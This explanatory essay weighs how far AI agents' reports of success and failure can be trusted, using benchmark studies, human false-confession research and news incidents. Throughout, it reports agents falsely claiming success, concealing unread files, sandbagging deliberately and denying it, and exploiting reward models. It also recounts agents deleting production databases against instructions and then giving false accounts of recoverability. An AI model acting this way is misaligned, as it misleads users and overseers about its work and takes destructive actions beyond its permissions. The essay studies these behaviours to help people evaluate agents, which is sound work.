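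Agents are much more likely to notice a failure when it is obvious. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents with software tools that sometimes went wrong. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% when it worked correctly.

If the developer's agent hides failures when it expects to get away with it, it will admit mainly the failures she would probably discover anyway. If it also has little reason to invent failures, its admission that three tests fail is very likely true, but she should worry that it left out other problems, such as a missing table that no test covers.

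An agent that fails to notice quiet faults will unintentionally omit them from its report. Its admissions may also be less reliable than those of an agent that hides faults, because an agent that misses real problems can also see problems that aren't there. If the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* had reported every suspicion as an admission, the likelihood ratio would have been about 3.4 for explicit errors and 2.2 for plausible wrong values. Both are far below the ratios of 25 or more for the small Countdown models, although a suspicion during the work is not the same as a final report.

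The developer could tell the agent in advance that she will inspect every table. An agent that hides failures would then have a reason to admit more of them, while one that hasn't noticed them would have nothing to add. The test is imperfect because the warning might also make an unobservant agent check its work more carefully. To tell which had happened, she would have to see whether the agent ran new checks before it changed its report.

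## How often agents' reports of success and failure prove true

The fourth premise of the everyday argument is that the speaker is in a position to know the facts. An agent learns whether its work is good mainly by checking it, so if its checks are poor, its reports will be unreliable even when it is candid.

### What agents learn from their own checks

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied how ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer check their own work. Each agent attempted all 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times. In one task, an agent had to finish a computer-checked proof that adding two numbers in either order gives the same result. Its first version failed to compile, with an error message that showed why, and its second version worked.

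Judging an agent's check requires knowing whether the work was correct at the time. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. The language models also noted whether the agent's next checks exposed an error.

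Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of runs. When a check flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but when no check did, it was right only 51.52% of the time. The checks flagged 61.43% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of the correct ones.

If we treat an exposed error like an admission of failure and a pass like a claim of success, those last two figures give approximate likelihood ratios. The ratio is about 6.3 (61.43 / 9.75) for an error finding and about 2.3 (90.25 / 38.57) for a pass, so an error finding deserves more weight. A few checks gave no usable result, so the true ratios differ slightly.

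An agent's error findings are more reliable than its passes only when enough of its solutions are wrong. About 68% of the first solutions were wrong, which made the error findings more likely to be right and the passes less likely. Suppose an agent's checks are just as good but only 100 of its 1,000 solutions are wrong. The checks would catch 61 of those and falsely report errors in 88 of the 900 correct ones, so only about 41% of the error findings would be right, compared with about 95% of the passes. With these likelihood ratios, passes are more reliable than error findings when fewer than about 38% of solutions are wrong.

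The figures above are averages over ten models, and the differences between models show the same effect.

| Model | First solutions that were wrong | Wrong solutions that checks exposed | Error findings that were right | Passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% | 69.8% | 98.7% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 57.8% | 85.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 49.6% | 86.9% | 64.2% |

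When Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten, reported an error in its own work, it was right more often than the others were, mainly because nearly everything it produced was wrong. The two stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors, perhaps because their errors are harder to spot.

A compiler error is stronger evidence that a program is broken than a successful compile is that it works, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. This difference doesn't depend on motive, since a compiler has none.

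Passes were weak evidence partly because many checks tested very little. The language models counted a check as a pass if it confirmed any one property of the solution, such as the existence of a file. Forty tests that someone else wrote for a database migration should reveal more, though they can still leave a table untested.

The study measured checks, which can differ from what agents told their users. The language models recorded an error whenever a check's output plainly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it. The models also made mistakes, classifying between 77% and 87% correctly on 20 runs that people had reviewed by hand.

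After the first check, the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they had exposed, so they had no failure to admit in those cases. The share of correct solutions rose from 31.93% to 57.34%. But multiplying the averages suggests that in about a fifth of runs, the first check exposed an error and the agent still finished with a wrong solution. Those agents had seen evidence of failure, although some may have believed they had fixed the problem.

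Errors that remain at the end can be much weaker evidence than errors in a first attempt. On *FeatureArc*, work that agents finished with their own tests still failing passed the hidden tests almost as often as work in general, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. This is possibly because agents fix the real faults they find, so many of the tests still failing at the end are themselves faulty. The developer's message about three failing tests also comes at the end of the work, so the ratio of 6.3 may be too high for it, though her tests are probably better than those an agent writes for itself.

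### Claims of success in customer service

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' final reports with what they had done. The larger of two datasets contained 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the public leaderboard of the tau2-bench benchmark. Agents built on eight models handled flight changes, returns and problems with customers' devices, and a program checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state.

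The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of them (35.6%), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In Advani's opening example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database contains no such refund. In another 753 (43.5%), the agent acknowledged that it had not completed the task. The closing messages in the remaining 361 were ambiguous.

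Models differed greatly. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, two Claude models in roughly a third, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the failures it reported as successes, it tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The type of task made an even larger difference.

| Domain | Conversations | Conversations that failed | Failures reported as successes | Failures acknowledged |
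|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 21.9% | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 22.2% | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 10.9% | 3% | 79% |

Only the agent could view and change the records in the airline and retail tasks, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer could also act and see the results. The agents may have been more candid in telecom because the customer would have caught a false claim, so they had little to gain from one. But a customer could also tell the agent that a device still didn't work, which would help the agent notice the failure without making it more honest. Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain of this kind and produced just 15 false successes, so other differences between the domains could explain the result.

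Most success claims can be true even when agents often claim success after failing. The agents succeeded in 8,146 conversations. If all of those had ended with a claim of success, 93% of all success claims would have been true. That is only a little higher than the 82.5% chance of success before reading the message. The likelihood ratio of a success claim would be at most about 2.8.

The matching figure for admissions is unknown, because Advani classified closing messages only in the conversations that failed. It would also be hard to obtain by Advani's method of searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to process", because an agent that correctly refuses a refund forbidden by company rules would use the same words.

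Advani tested whether another model could read the conversation and tell if an agent's report of success was true, using five models and several sets of instructions. The best combination of model and instructions rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judging models gave too much credit to confident closing messages, even when they had a full description of the task and the actions it required.

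A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of earlier conversations scored about 83% on tasks it had not seen. If a company inspected one conversation in ten, it would find 72% of the false successes by using the classifier to choose them, and 13% by using the best judge. About half of the conversations the classifier flagged would be false alarms. It also did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A record of how an agent's past reports turned out therefore seems more useful than a careful reading of one report, at least while the agent keeps doing the same kind of work.

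### An explicit choice between success and failure

The second dataset came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands in simulated apps for shopping, payments, music and email. When an agent finishes, it records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording.

Advani's tables show how often each status was right for the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. These agents recorded "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of those runs had failed, leaving 589 true reports (29%). They recorded "fail" 454 times, and all of those runs had failed. The tables divide the 454 slightly differently between the two designs, but the totals agree. Another 1,042 runs ended without any status.

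At face value, every admission of failure was true and most claims of success were false. If none of the 589 successful runs produced a false admission, the false-admission rate is probably below about 0.5%. The agents admitted 24% of the failures for which they gave a status, so an admission would be at least 47 times as likely after a failure as after a success.

This calculation may be flawed because the benchmark's tests inspect the databases after a run, and the status is itself a database entry. Advani does not establish whether recording "fail" is enough to make a run fail the tests. If it is, no run could combine a "fail" status with a successful result, and the scoring alone would produce the perfect record. The 454 admissions are therefore good evidence that agents can admit failure, but not that they never do so falsely.

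The models were also old, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 3, so neither percentage is strong evidence about current agents. The effect of the software around the model may be more lasting. Two other agent designs, built on models from the same families, recorded "success" 2,602 times and never recorded "fail", because they recorded success whenever they finished, whatever had happened. A person relying on one of those designs would learn nothing from the absence of a failure report.

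### Agents that operate a desktop

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The main agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 of 361 tasks. In 64 of its 71 failures, it claimed success at the end, and in 61 of those it mentioned no difficulty. In six others it ran out of steps, and in the last a content filter stopped it. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

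The agent's claims of success were right 267 times out of 331 (80.7%). Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, but those made after more than fifty steps were right only 41% of the time. A developer can usually see how long an agent took, so she can use this to help judge a claim without inspecting the work.

The agent sometimes seemed to know it was failing. In one failed run, it wrote in its reasoning that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done. Its instructions partly explain this. They told it to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible, but also to reserve the failure command for unrecoverable errors such as a lost connection. They also told it not to question an earlier stage of the system, which had judged the task feasible.

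That earlier stage wrongly approved seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent correctly reasoned that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier judgment. The earlier stage used the same model, but its only job was to decide whether a task could be done. It declared 20 tasks impossible and was right every time. The model could evidently recognize some impossible tasks and report them when that was its job.

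Kumar and colleagues gave the same 361 tasks to a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It solved 113 and admitted failure in 142 runs. The researchers conclude that greater capability had removed the agent's willingness to report trouble. Comparing two agents can't establish this, because they also differed in training, software and instructions.

Between 88% and 92% of the weaker agent's 142 admissions of failure were true. The researchers do not report the exact number, but their other counts give this range. The agent claimed success 214 times and was right in 96 of those cases, so the other 17 of its 113 successes were among the 147 runs in which it did not claim success. It admitted failure in all but five of those 147 runs. Between 12 and 17 of the admissions therefore followed a success, and between 125 and 130 followed a failure.

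| | Weaker agent's admissions of failure | Weaker agent's claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 142 | 214 |
| Share that were true | 88–92% | 44.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.4–4.9 | 1.8 |

This is one of the few cases in which both rates can be estimated from final reports, and it supports the asymmetry. The estimate may be too low, because a few of the 12 to 17 apparently false admissions may have been correct statements that a task could not be done. Some tasks were impossible, and correct refusals evidently count as successes on the benchmark, since the main agent's 20 refusals are not among its failures.

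However, 147 is also the number of runs in which the weaker agent reached the 100-step limit, so most of its admissions seem to come from those runs. An agent that has run out of steps can know that something is wrong without judging the quality of its work. These admissions therefore do not show that it could recognize a failure in work it thought it had finished.

### Incomplete reviews

Smyth and colleagues studied agents' reports of a simpler fact, whether they had opened all the files they were asked to review. The agents' own records showed whether they had. The researchers ran twelve models on five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to read them all.

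Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 reviews, or 67.9%. They admitted the gap in 19.6% of those reviews, did not mention it in 27.5%, and claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of admission, admitting the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 3 of 78.

These figures imply that a claim of complete review was worth very little on these tasks. Agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times, and they opened every file in only 366 reviews. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366, fewer than half of their claims would have been true. The standard was also lenient, because seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it.

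The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could measure how many the agents missed. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. An admission was therefore a sign of unusually poor coverage. It let the reader know that the review was incomplete, but it would have been a mistake to trust the agent's findings because of its candour.

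When the researchers required six of the models to divide the work among subagents (agents that report back to the main one), the reviews covered more files. But the reviews that were still incomplete were just as misleading as before or more so, and between 83% and 100% of them did not disclose the gap. A main agent that relies on its subagents' reports is in the same position as the developer, and it may know less about the work than an agent that did everything itself.

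The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and adjusted them until they brought out the behaviour, so we shouldn't expect two thirds of ordinary reviews to be incomplete. They also cite a study by Tang and others of 20,574 real coding sessions, which found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That is a share of misaligned episodes, not of all reports, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely the next report is to be false.

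Companies have begun to look for false reports of success themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which describe the models' tests and risks, include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Both companies are measuring false success, which is the more common error and probably the more harmful one, but a developer deciding how far to trust an admission of failure also needs to know how often agents report failure when they have succeeded.

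### Failures that announce themselves

Agents report failure much more reliably when they get a clear sign that they have failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts that they could get only by using a tool, such as the balance of an invented bank account. The tool always either reported an error or reported success but returned something useless.

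The main results cover 688 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told to base its answers on what the tool returned. The researchers called an answer dishonest if it gave a value without any warning, or if it withheld the value but gave a false reason.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An explicit error or time-out | 0% |
| "Success", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
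| "Success", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with outdated information | 18.6% |
| "Success", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", with the response cut off | 3.5% |

The model misled the user about none of the 172 explicit errors, but it gave a dishonest answer about 19% of the time for other kinds of failure. Removing the instruction to rely on the tool lowered the overall rate of dishonest answers only from 14.1% to 10.2%, so the instruction doesn't fully explain them.

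The 45.3% figure does not separate careless answers from far more dangerous ones. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest even if it only repeated the useless value, for example by giving an account balance as a string of garbled symbols. Few users would believe that answer, but they might believe an invented balance of $4,182.30.

When instructed to rely on the tool, this model withheld the value and gave a false reason, such as a privacy policy, in only one of 688 answers. Without that instruction, it did so in about 12 answers. When it admitted that it had no answer, its explanation was usually right too, perhaps because the tool's response had supplied it.

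The result fits *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which found that agents recognized explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. It suggests that many false reports of success come from ignorance or inattention, not from a settled habit of hiding failures. The reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied fit less neatly. An agent can see which files it has opened, but to notice that it has missed one, it has to compare that record with the full list of files, and it may not do so. Three failed tests shown on the screen are more like explicit errors, so the developer can expect an agent to report them more often than a missing table.

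### The rate that most studies leave out

The likelihood ratio of an admission depends on how often agents report failure after succeeding, which most of these studies did not measure. Advani did not examine the closing messages of successful customer-service conversations. Smyth and colleagues did not check for false admissions in reviews that covered every file. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, every tool failed, so a report of failure could not be false. Luo and colleagues counted false alarms in agents' checks, but not in agents' reports.

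The omission is understandable, since a false report of success can leave a customer without a refund, while a false report of failure usually just wastes some time. But how much an admission is worth depends heavily on the missing false-admission rate. The table below combines the 19.6% admission rate from the file reviews with two invented false-admission rates, first assuming as many incomplete reviews as the study found and then assuming far fewer.

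| False-admission rate | Likelihood ratio of an admission | Admissions that are true if 67.9% of reviews are incomplete | Admissions that are true if 10% are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39 | 98.8% | 81% |
| 5% | 3.9 | 89% | 30% |

On hard tasks that agents usually fail, most admissions would be true at either rate, so a developer would hardly notice the difference. On routine tasks, which agents rarely fail, a false-admission rate of 5% would make most admissions false. Benchmarks usually consist of hard tasks, because easy ones do not separate good models from bad ones. An agent that does everyday work well may therefore have a lower share of true admissions there than on a benchmark.

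To count false admissions, researchers also need to know exactly what the agent was admitting. Of the reviews in which agents opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. If an agent opened every file and then wrote that its review was incomplete, its admission would be false under the researchers' lenient measure but might well be true.

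## False and empty admissions, by people and by AI agents

The third premise of the everyday argument is that a speaker who makes a damaging report gains nothing that outweighs the damage. If this holds for AI agents, they should very rarely make false admissions. Research shows that it often fails for people, sometimes only because the speaker wants an unpleasant conversation to end.

### Why innocent people confess

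By 2020, DNA evidence had cleared 375 people in the United States, according to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. About 29% of the cases involved a false confession. The figure covers only wrongful convictions, and nobody knows what share of all confessions are false. Still, these cases show that innocent people confess even to crimes that carry decades in prison.

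Psychologists usually sort false confessions into three types, which Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman proposed in 1985. People make *voluntary* false confessions without any pressure from the police, perhaps to get attention or to protect the culprit. Some 200 people confessed to kidnapping Charles Lindbergh's baby son in 1932. People make *compliant* false confessions to escape an interrogation or obtain a promised benefit, knowing that they are innocent. In an *internalised* false confession, the suspect comes to believe that he committed the crime. He gains nothing and is sincere, so the third premise holds, but the confession is still false.

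In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) produced false confessions in a laboratory. Students typed letters that another person read aloud, after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and lose data. A minute later the computer crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. Although none of them had pressed it, 69% signed a confession, 28% later told someone else that they had caused the crash, apparently believing it, and 9% made up details of how they did it.

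The person reading the letters was secretly working for the experimenters. When she read fast and claimed to have seen the student hit the key, every student signed the confession and 65% came to believe they had hit it. When she read slowly and said she had seen nothing, 35% signed and none came to believe it. The students who typed fast could not be sure whether they had hit the key, so they had little evidence to contradict a witness. An agent that has taken hundreds of actions might be in a similar position when a confident user accuses it of something, unless it checks the log.

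Every student in that experiment was innocent, so it measured only a false-admission rate. *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano and colleagues, 2005) measured the true-admission rate as well. The researchers arranged for some students to break a rule by helping a partner with a logic problem, then accused both guilty and innocent students and asked them to sign a confession. The interrogator played down the offence and offered sympathetic excuses to some students, offered a deal to others, and used both approaches with some. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas given earlier.

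| Interrogator's tactics | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Likelihood ratio of a confession | Likelihood ratio of a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Sympathetic excuses | 81% | 18% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The two tactics together nearly doubled the share of guilty students who confessed, but multiplied the share of innocent students who did by seven. When both were used, refusing to confess was stronger evidence of innocence than confessing was of guilt, which reversed the usual asymmetry.

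People seem to be bad at discounting confessions made under pressure. In *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Sukel gave mock jurors the transcript of a murder trial. In one version, the defendant confessed only after an aggressive interrogation by a detective who waved a gun. Jurors who read this version recognised that the confession was involuntary and tended to say it had not influenced them, but they convicted more often than jurors who read of no confession. Likewise, a developer who has bullied an AI agent into an admission may know that she did so and still give the admission too much weight.

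### Apologies that concede nothing

Language models face a mild form of this pressure whenever a user tells them they are wrong. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how 14 models respond. Each model answered questions about subjects such as health, law and history, and then received a scripted objection regardless of whether its answer was right. The objections ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another model classified the 32,340 replies.

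The models apologised in 32.7% of replies, but in 58.7% of those they kept their original claim. They kept it in 68.1% of the replies without an apology, so the difference is small. By these figures, about 39% of the replies that changed the claim contained an apology, compared with about 30% of those that kept it. As a sign that the model has changed its answer, an apology therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. (The classifying model found apologies very reliably, but it often disagreed with a human expert about whether a claim had been kept or merely softened, so this ratio is rough.)

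Apologies appeared in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. The strong objections were blunter but contained no better evidence, so the extra apologies were responses to the user's tone.

Most of the apologies for factual answers probably followed correct answers. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the models' original answers to factual questions were correct. If the models apologised for these answers about as often as for the rest, at most one apology in eight followed a real mistake. An apology isn't always an admission, since people also say sorry for causing confusion, but a user looking for an admission will probably read it as one.

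Some models do drop their original claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. In a 2024 experiment that the paper cites, models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked something like "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. A model that withdraws a correct answer has made a false admission, which has worse consequences than an empty apology.

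These were chat models answering questions without tools. An agent has a log of what it did and can open a file or rerun a test before it replies, so it has less excuse for admitting to a fault that doesn't exist.

### Confessing to whatever the question describes

A question can also suggest the fault. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked ordinary models about four bad habits that other researchers had trained into experimental models: inventing academic citations, dodging requests that could increase animal suffering, flattering users who seemed to work at Anthropic, and promoting themselves over rival models. The ordinary models hadn't been through that training, so the researchers counted any admission as a false confession.

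Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, confessed in answer to 31 of 160 questions, at a rate of 17.5% to 20% for each habit. Two newer models from Alibaba confessed much less often. Qwen3.5-27B did so once and Qwen3.6-27B four times, and neither exceeded 2.5% for any habit. Some of these confessions may be partly true, because ordinary models do sometimes invent citations.

False-confession rates like these limit how strong the evidence from any confession can be. Even if a model with one of the habits always admitted it, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 5 at Llama's rate and 40 at Qwen3.6-27B's. If one model in 100 had the habit, at least 95% of confessions would be false at Llama's rate, and about 71% at Qwen3.6-27B's.

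Llama's answers also depended on the wording. It said yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret objective. Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that did have a hidden objective, because other researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the models that score answers during training. Eleven of the questions in their results describe something true of the trained version and false of the original. The trained version admitted to three of these things and the original to four. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, but a confession would not have helped anyone tell the two models apart.

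Llama 3.3 70B confessed falsely on three of 11 further questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Three models from Google and OpenAI made no false confessions. So this is a weakness of particular models, and a model's maker can apparently avoid it.

A developer should not apply these rates directly to an agent's final report. The questions were about a model's own dispositions, which it may be unable to observe, whereas an agent can read a test result in the log. The experiment is closer to her situation if she asks the agent *why* something went wrong and suggests a reason. For example, if she asks, "Did you skip the check because you were in a hurry?", the agent may say yes without any way of knowing whether that is true.

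### Claims of inability

Saying "I can't do this" can serve a worker's own interest, because it lets them stop working. Agents don't get tired, but training could still favour giving up early if, for instance, it penalised long runs to save computing time. The agents that Zeng and colleagues tested sometimes stopped early without repairing known faults, so some claims of inability are at best premature.

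A model can also hide an ability by pretending not to have it, as o3 did when a good score would have prevented its release. Cooney and colleagues built models that do this deliberately, to test lie detectors. One of them does its best on mathematics questions in other languages, but when the questions are in English, it reasons that it wants to do badly and works out which mistake would look most plausible. Its final answer contains that mistake and doesn't mention the plan. If a user asks directly whether it does this, the model denies it.

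Another of their models believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. Most people would find this reply commendably modest.

In both cases, the user would learn more by having the task tried again than by asking more questions. The mathematics model solves the problem when asked in Spanish. An agent that says it could not fix three tests might fix them in a fresh attempt, or another agent might. Success would show that the job was possible, while another failure would be only weak evidence that it was impossible.

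Lie detectors are not yet a good alternative. The researchers tested four of them on the models they had trained to conceal things. Three relied on internal activity or on the probabilities of particular words, and these scored between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The fourth, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 82%, but its task was easier because the researchers had selected models that spelled out in their reasoning what they were hiding.

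Evaluators can also easily see concealment where there is none. One published collection of test questions labels a model as lying if it answers correctly when the question is worded innocently but wrongly when the wording suggests a harmful purpose. Using an automated check, Cooney and colleagues disputed 34% of the answers labelled as lies. They also suspect that about a third of the underlying questions have faulty answer keys, so some models labelled as lying may have been marked against a wrong answer.

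### Small admissions that leave out larger faults

People often admit to part of what they did. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *"I Cheated, but Only a Little"*, paid people for predicting coin tosses and let them report their own scores, so that they could cheat, and then gave them a chance to confess. Many of the cheats confessed to only some of their cheating, and partial confessions were especially common among those who had cheated as much as possible. They expected a partial confession to be more believable than none, and they were right. (They did not expect it to make them feel worse than either a full confession or silence, but it did.)

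This is a serious problem for the everyday argument, because a partial confession harms the speaker a little but makes the rest of the story more believable. Justice O'Connor's reason for splitting up mixed statements in *Williamson* applies here too, except that here the speaker misleads by leaving something out, so there may be no false sentence to reject.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes what may be an example of an admission that leaves out the greater fault. While trying to undo an error, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped everything in it. It responded, "Sorry, typo". There may well have been a typo, but the greater fault was deleting a directory without checking what it was.

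An agent's partial admission isn't necessarily calculated, because the agent may have noticed only the small fault. In the reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the agents that admitted leaving files unopened had also missed most of the planted defects.

### Three agents that destroyed data

In three well-known incidents, an AI agent deleted a large amount of someone's data and admitted it in striking words, but the admissions came about in different ways.

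In September 2026, a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project in which it could test changes without touching the originals. According to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there.

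The agent then told the developer, Craig, to stop and read, and added "I broke something" (the English wording in the headline of Fadilpašić, 2026). As far as the published accounts show, nobody had asked. The script had already finished, so the warning could not prevent the deletion, but it was still useful because anything written to a disk after a deletion can overwrite files that might otherwise be recovered. Without the warning, a quick look might also have misled Craig, because Git, which stored the project's history, could still list thousands of file names although their contents were gone.

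The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, 48,218 from the working project and 7,332 from the old mirror. Antipov notes that the scale has not been independently confirmed. The story appeared in several countries, but the coverage seems to go back to a single, since-deleted Reddit post by the developer, so the number of articles doesn't make it more credible. No account quotes the agent on why it had been careless, which makes this the cleanest admission of the three.

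The confession in the PocketOS case is much longer and much less useful. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026), which describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. Crane writes that the agent produced its confession "when asked to explain itself". He already knew by then that the data was gone, so he did not learn of the deletion from the confession.

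The agent's confession contained some claims that Crane could check. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as confirming that they matched Cursor's published instructions and his project's own rules. This shows that the agent quoted its instructions accurately, which is easy for a program that has been given the text. One of the rules, in the text that Gizmodo reproduces, forbids destructive Git commands that the user has not requested. Deleting a database volume is not a Git command. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than a destructive Git command, which is fair, but it stretched the rule to accuse itself of breaking it.

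The agent also stated that it had not read the hosting company's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. A log of its actions would show whether that is true, but could not confirm its statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Nor could a log confirm the motive quoted in Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, that it had wanted to fix a mismatch in login credentials. If the agent wrote down its reasoning before the deletion, Crane could compare that record with these later statements. Otherwise, they are explanations composed afterwards for someone who had demanded one. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* sensibly advised readers to be skeptical of some of the details because they came from the chatbot.

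The agent called the deletion irreversible, but it was not. According to Tom's Hardware, the hosting company, Railway, restored the data, apparently in full. The agent can hardly be blamed for the error, because Railway had at first indicated that it could not recover the database.

Replit's coding agent made a similar mistake with less excuse. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the agent and had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted breaking his instructions and said it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. It also told him he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every earlier version, but the rollback function worked when he tried it.

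Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, so that part of the admission was true. The agent's claim that the data could not be recovered was false. Because this claim made the agent look worse, Lemkin should have found it especially credible under the everyday argument. If he had acted on it, he would have lost data he could have recovered with a few clicks. A false admission that persuades the user to give up can therefore be as harmful as a false report of success.

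"Panicked" is probably the least reliable word in any of these statements. A person who says it may be remembering a feeling, but a language model playing a contrite assistant may write it only because people who have deleted a database often say they panicked.

| Incident | Who raised the matter | What other evidence supports | What the agent got wrong or may have made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, September 2026 | The agent | The deletions, from the script's log as the developer reported it | Nothing known |
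| PocketOS, April 2026 | The founder | The deletion and the wording of the rules | That the loss was irreversible; that it had guessed; its wish to fix the credentials |
| Replit, July 2025 | The user | The deletion | That the data could not be restored; that it had panicked |

All three agents had really deleted the data, but this is no evidence that agents' confessions to disasters are usually true. Journalists write about such confessions because the damage was real. If an agent said it had lost a database that was still intact, it would cause a few minutes of alarm and journalists would not report it, so we cannot estimate the rate of false admissions from news reports.

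### What makes an admission informative

An agent that volunteers an admission may tell the user something she didn't know. If she is already looking at an empty database, she learns almost nothing when the agent agrees that it is empty, and the agent is under pressure to give an explanation that satisfies her. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes an agent that told its user "You're right to be angry" and blamed its "own carelessness". The professor already knew about the deletion, and "carelessness" could describe the cause of almost any accident.

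Specific details help because a false admission is unlikely to get them right by chance. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, the agent's account of the accident included the exact commands that had run, so the person who replied could see how the agent had deleted the files and suggest what to try next. Anyone with the log could confirm those commands.

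But details are evidence only if the speaker did not get them from the questioner. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett read the records of some 40 people who had confessed to crimes and were later cleared by DNA evidence. Almost all of the confessions contained specific facts about the crime, often ones the public did not know, and in many cases the police had probably disclosed them during questioning. Similarly, if a user complains that an agent deleted the invoices table on Tuesday and the agent confesses to exactly that, the details don't make its confession more credible, because she supplied them.

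She can avoid this by asking what state the database is in instead of whether the agent broke it. She could also ask about a fault she knows did not happen. Cooney and colleagues used similar control questions in their tests. They asked a model that secretly assumed the user's gender whether it also knew the user's age or hair colour. If an agent confesses to the invented fault, its confessions to suggested faults are weak evidence, although it may still be reliable about faults it brings up itself.

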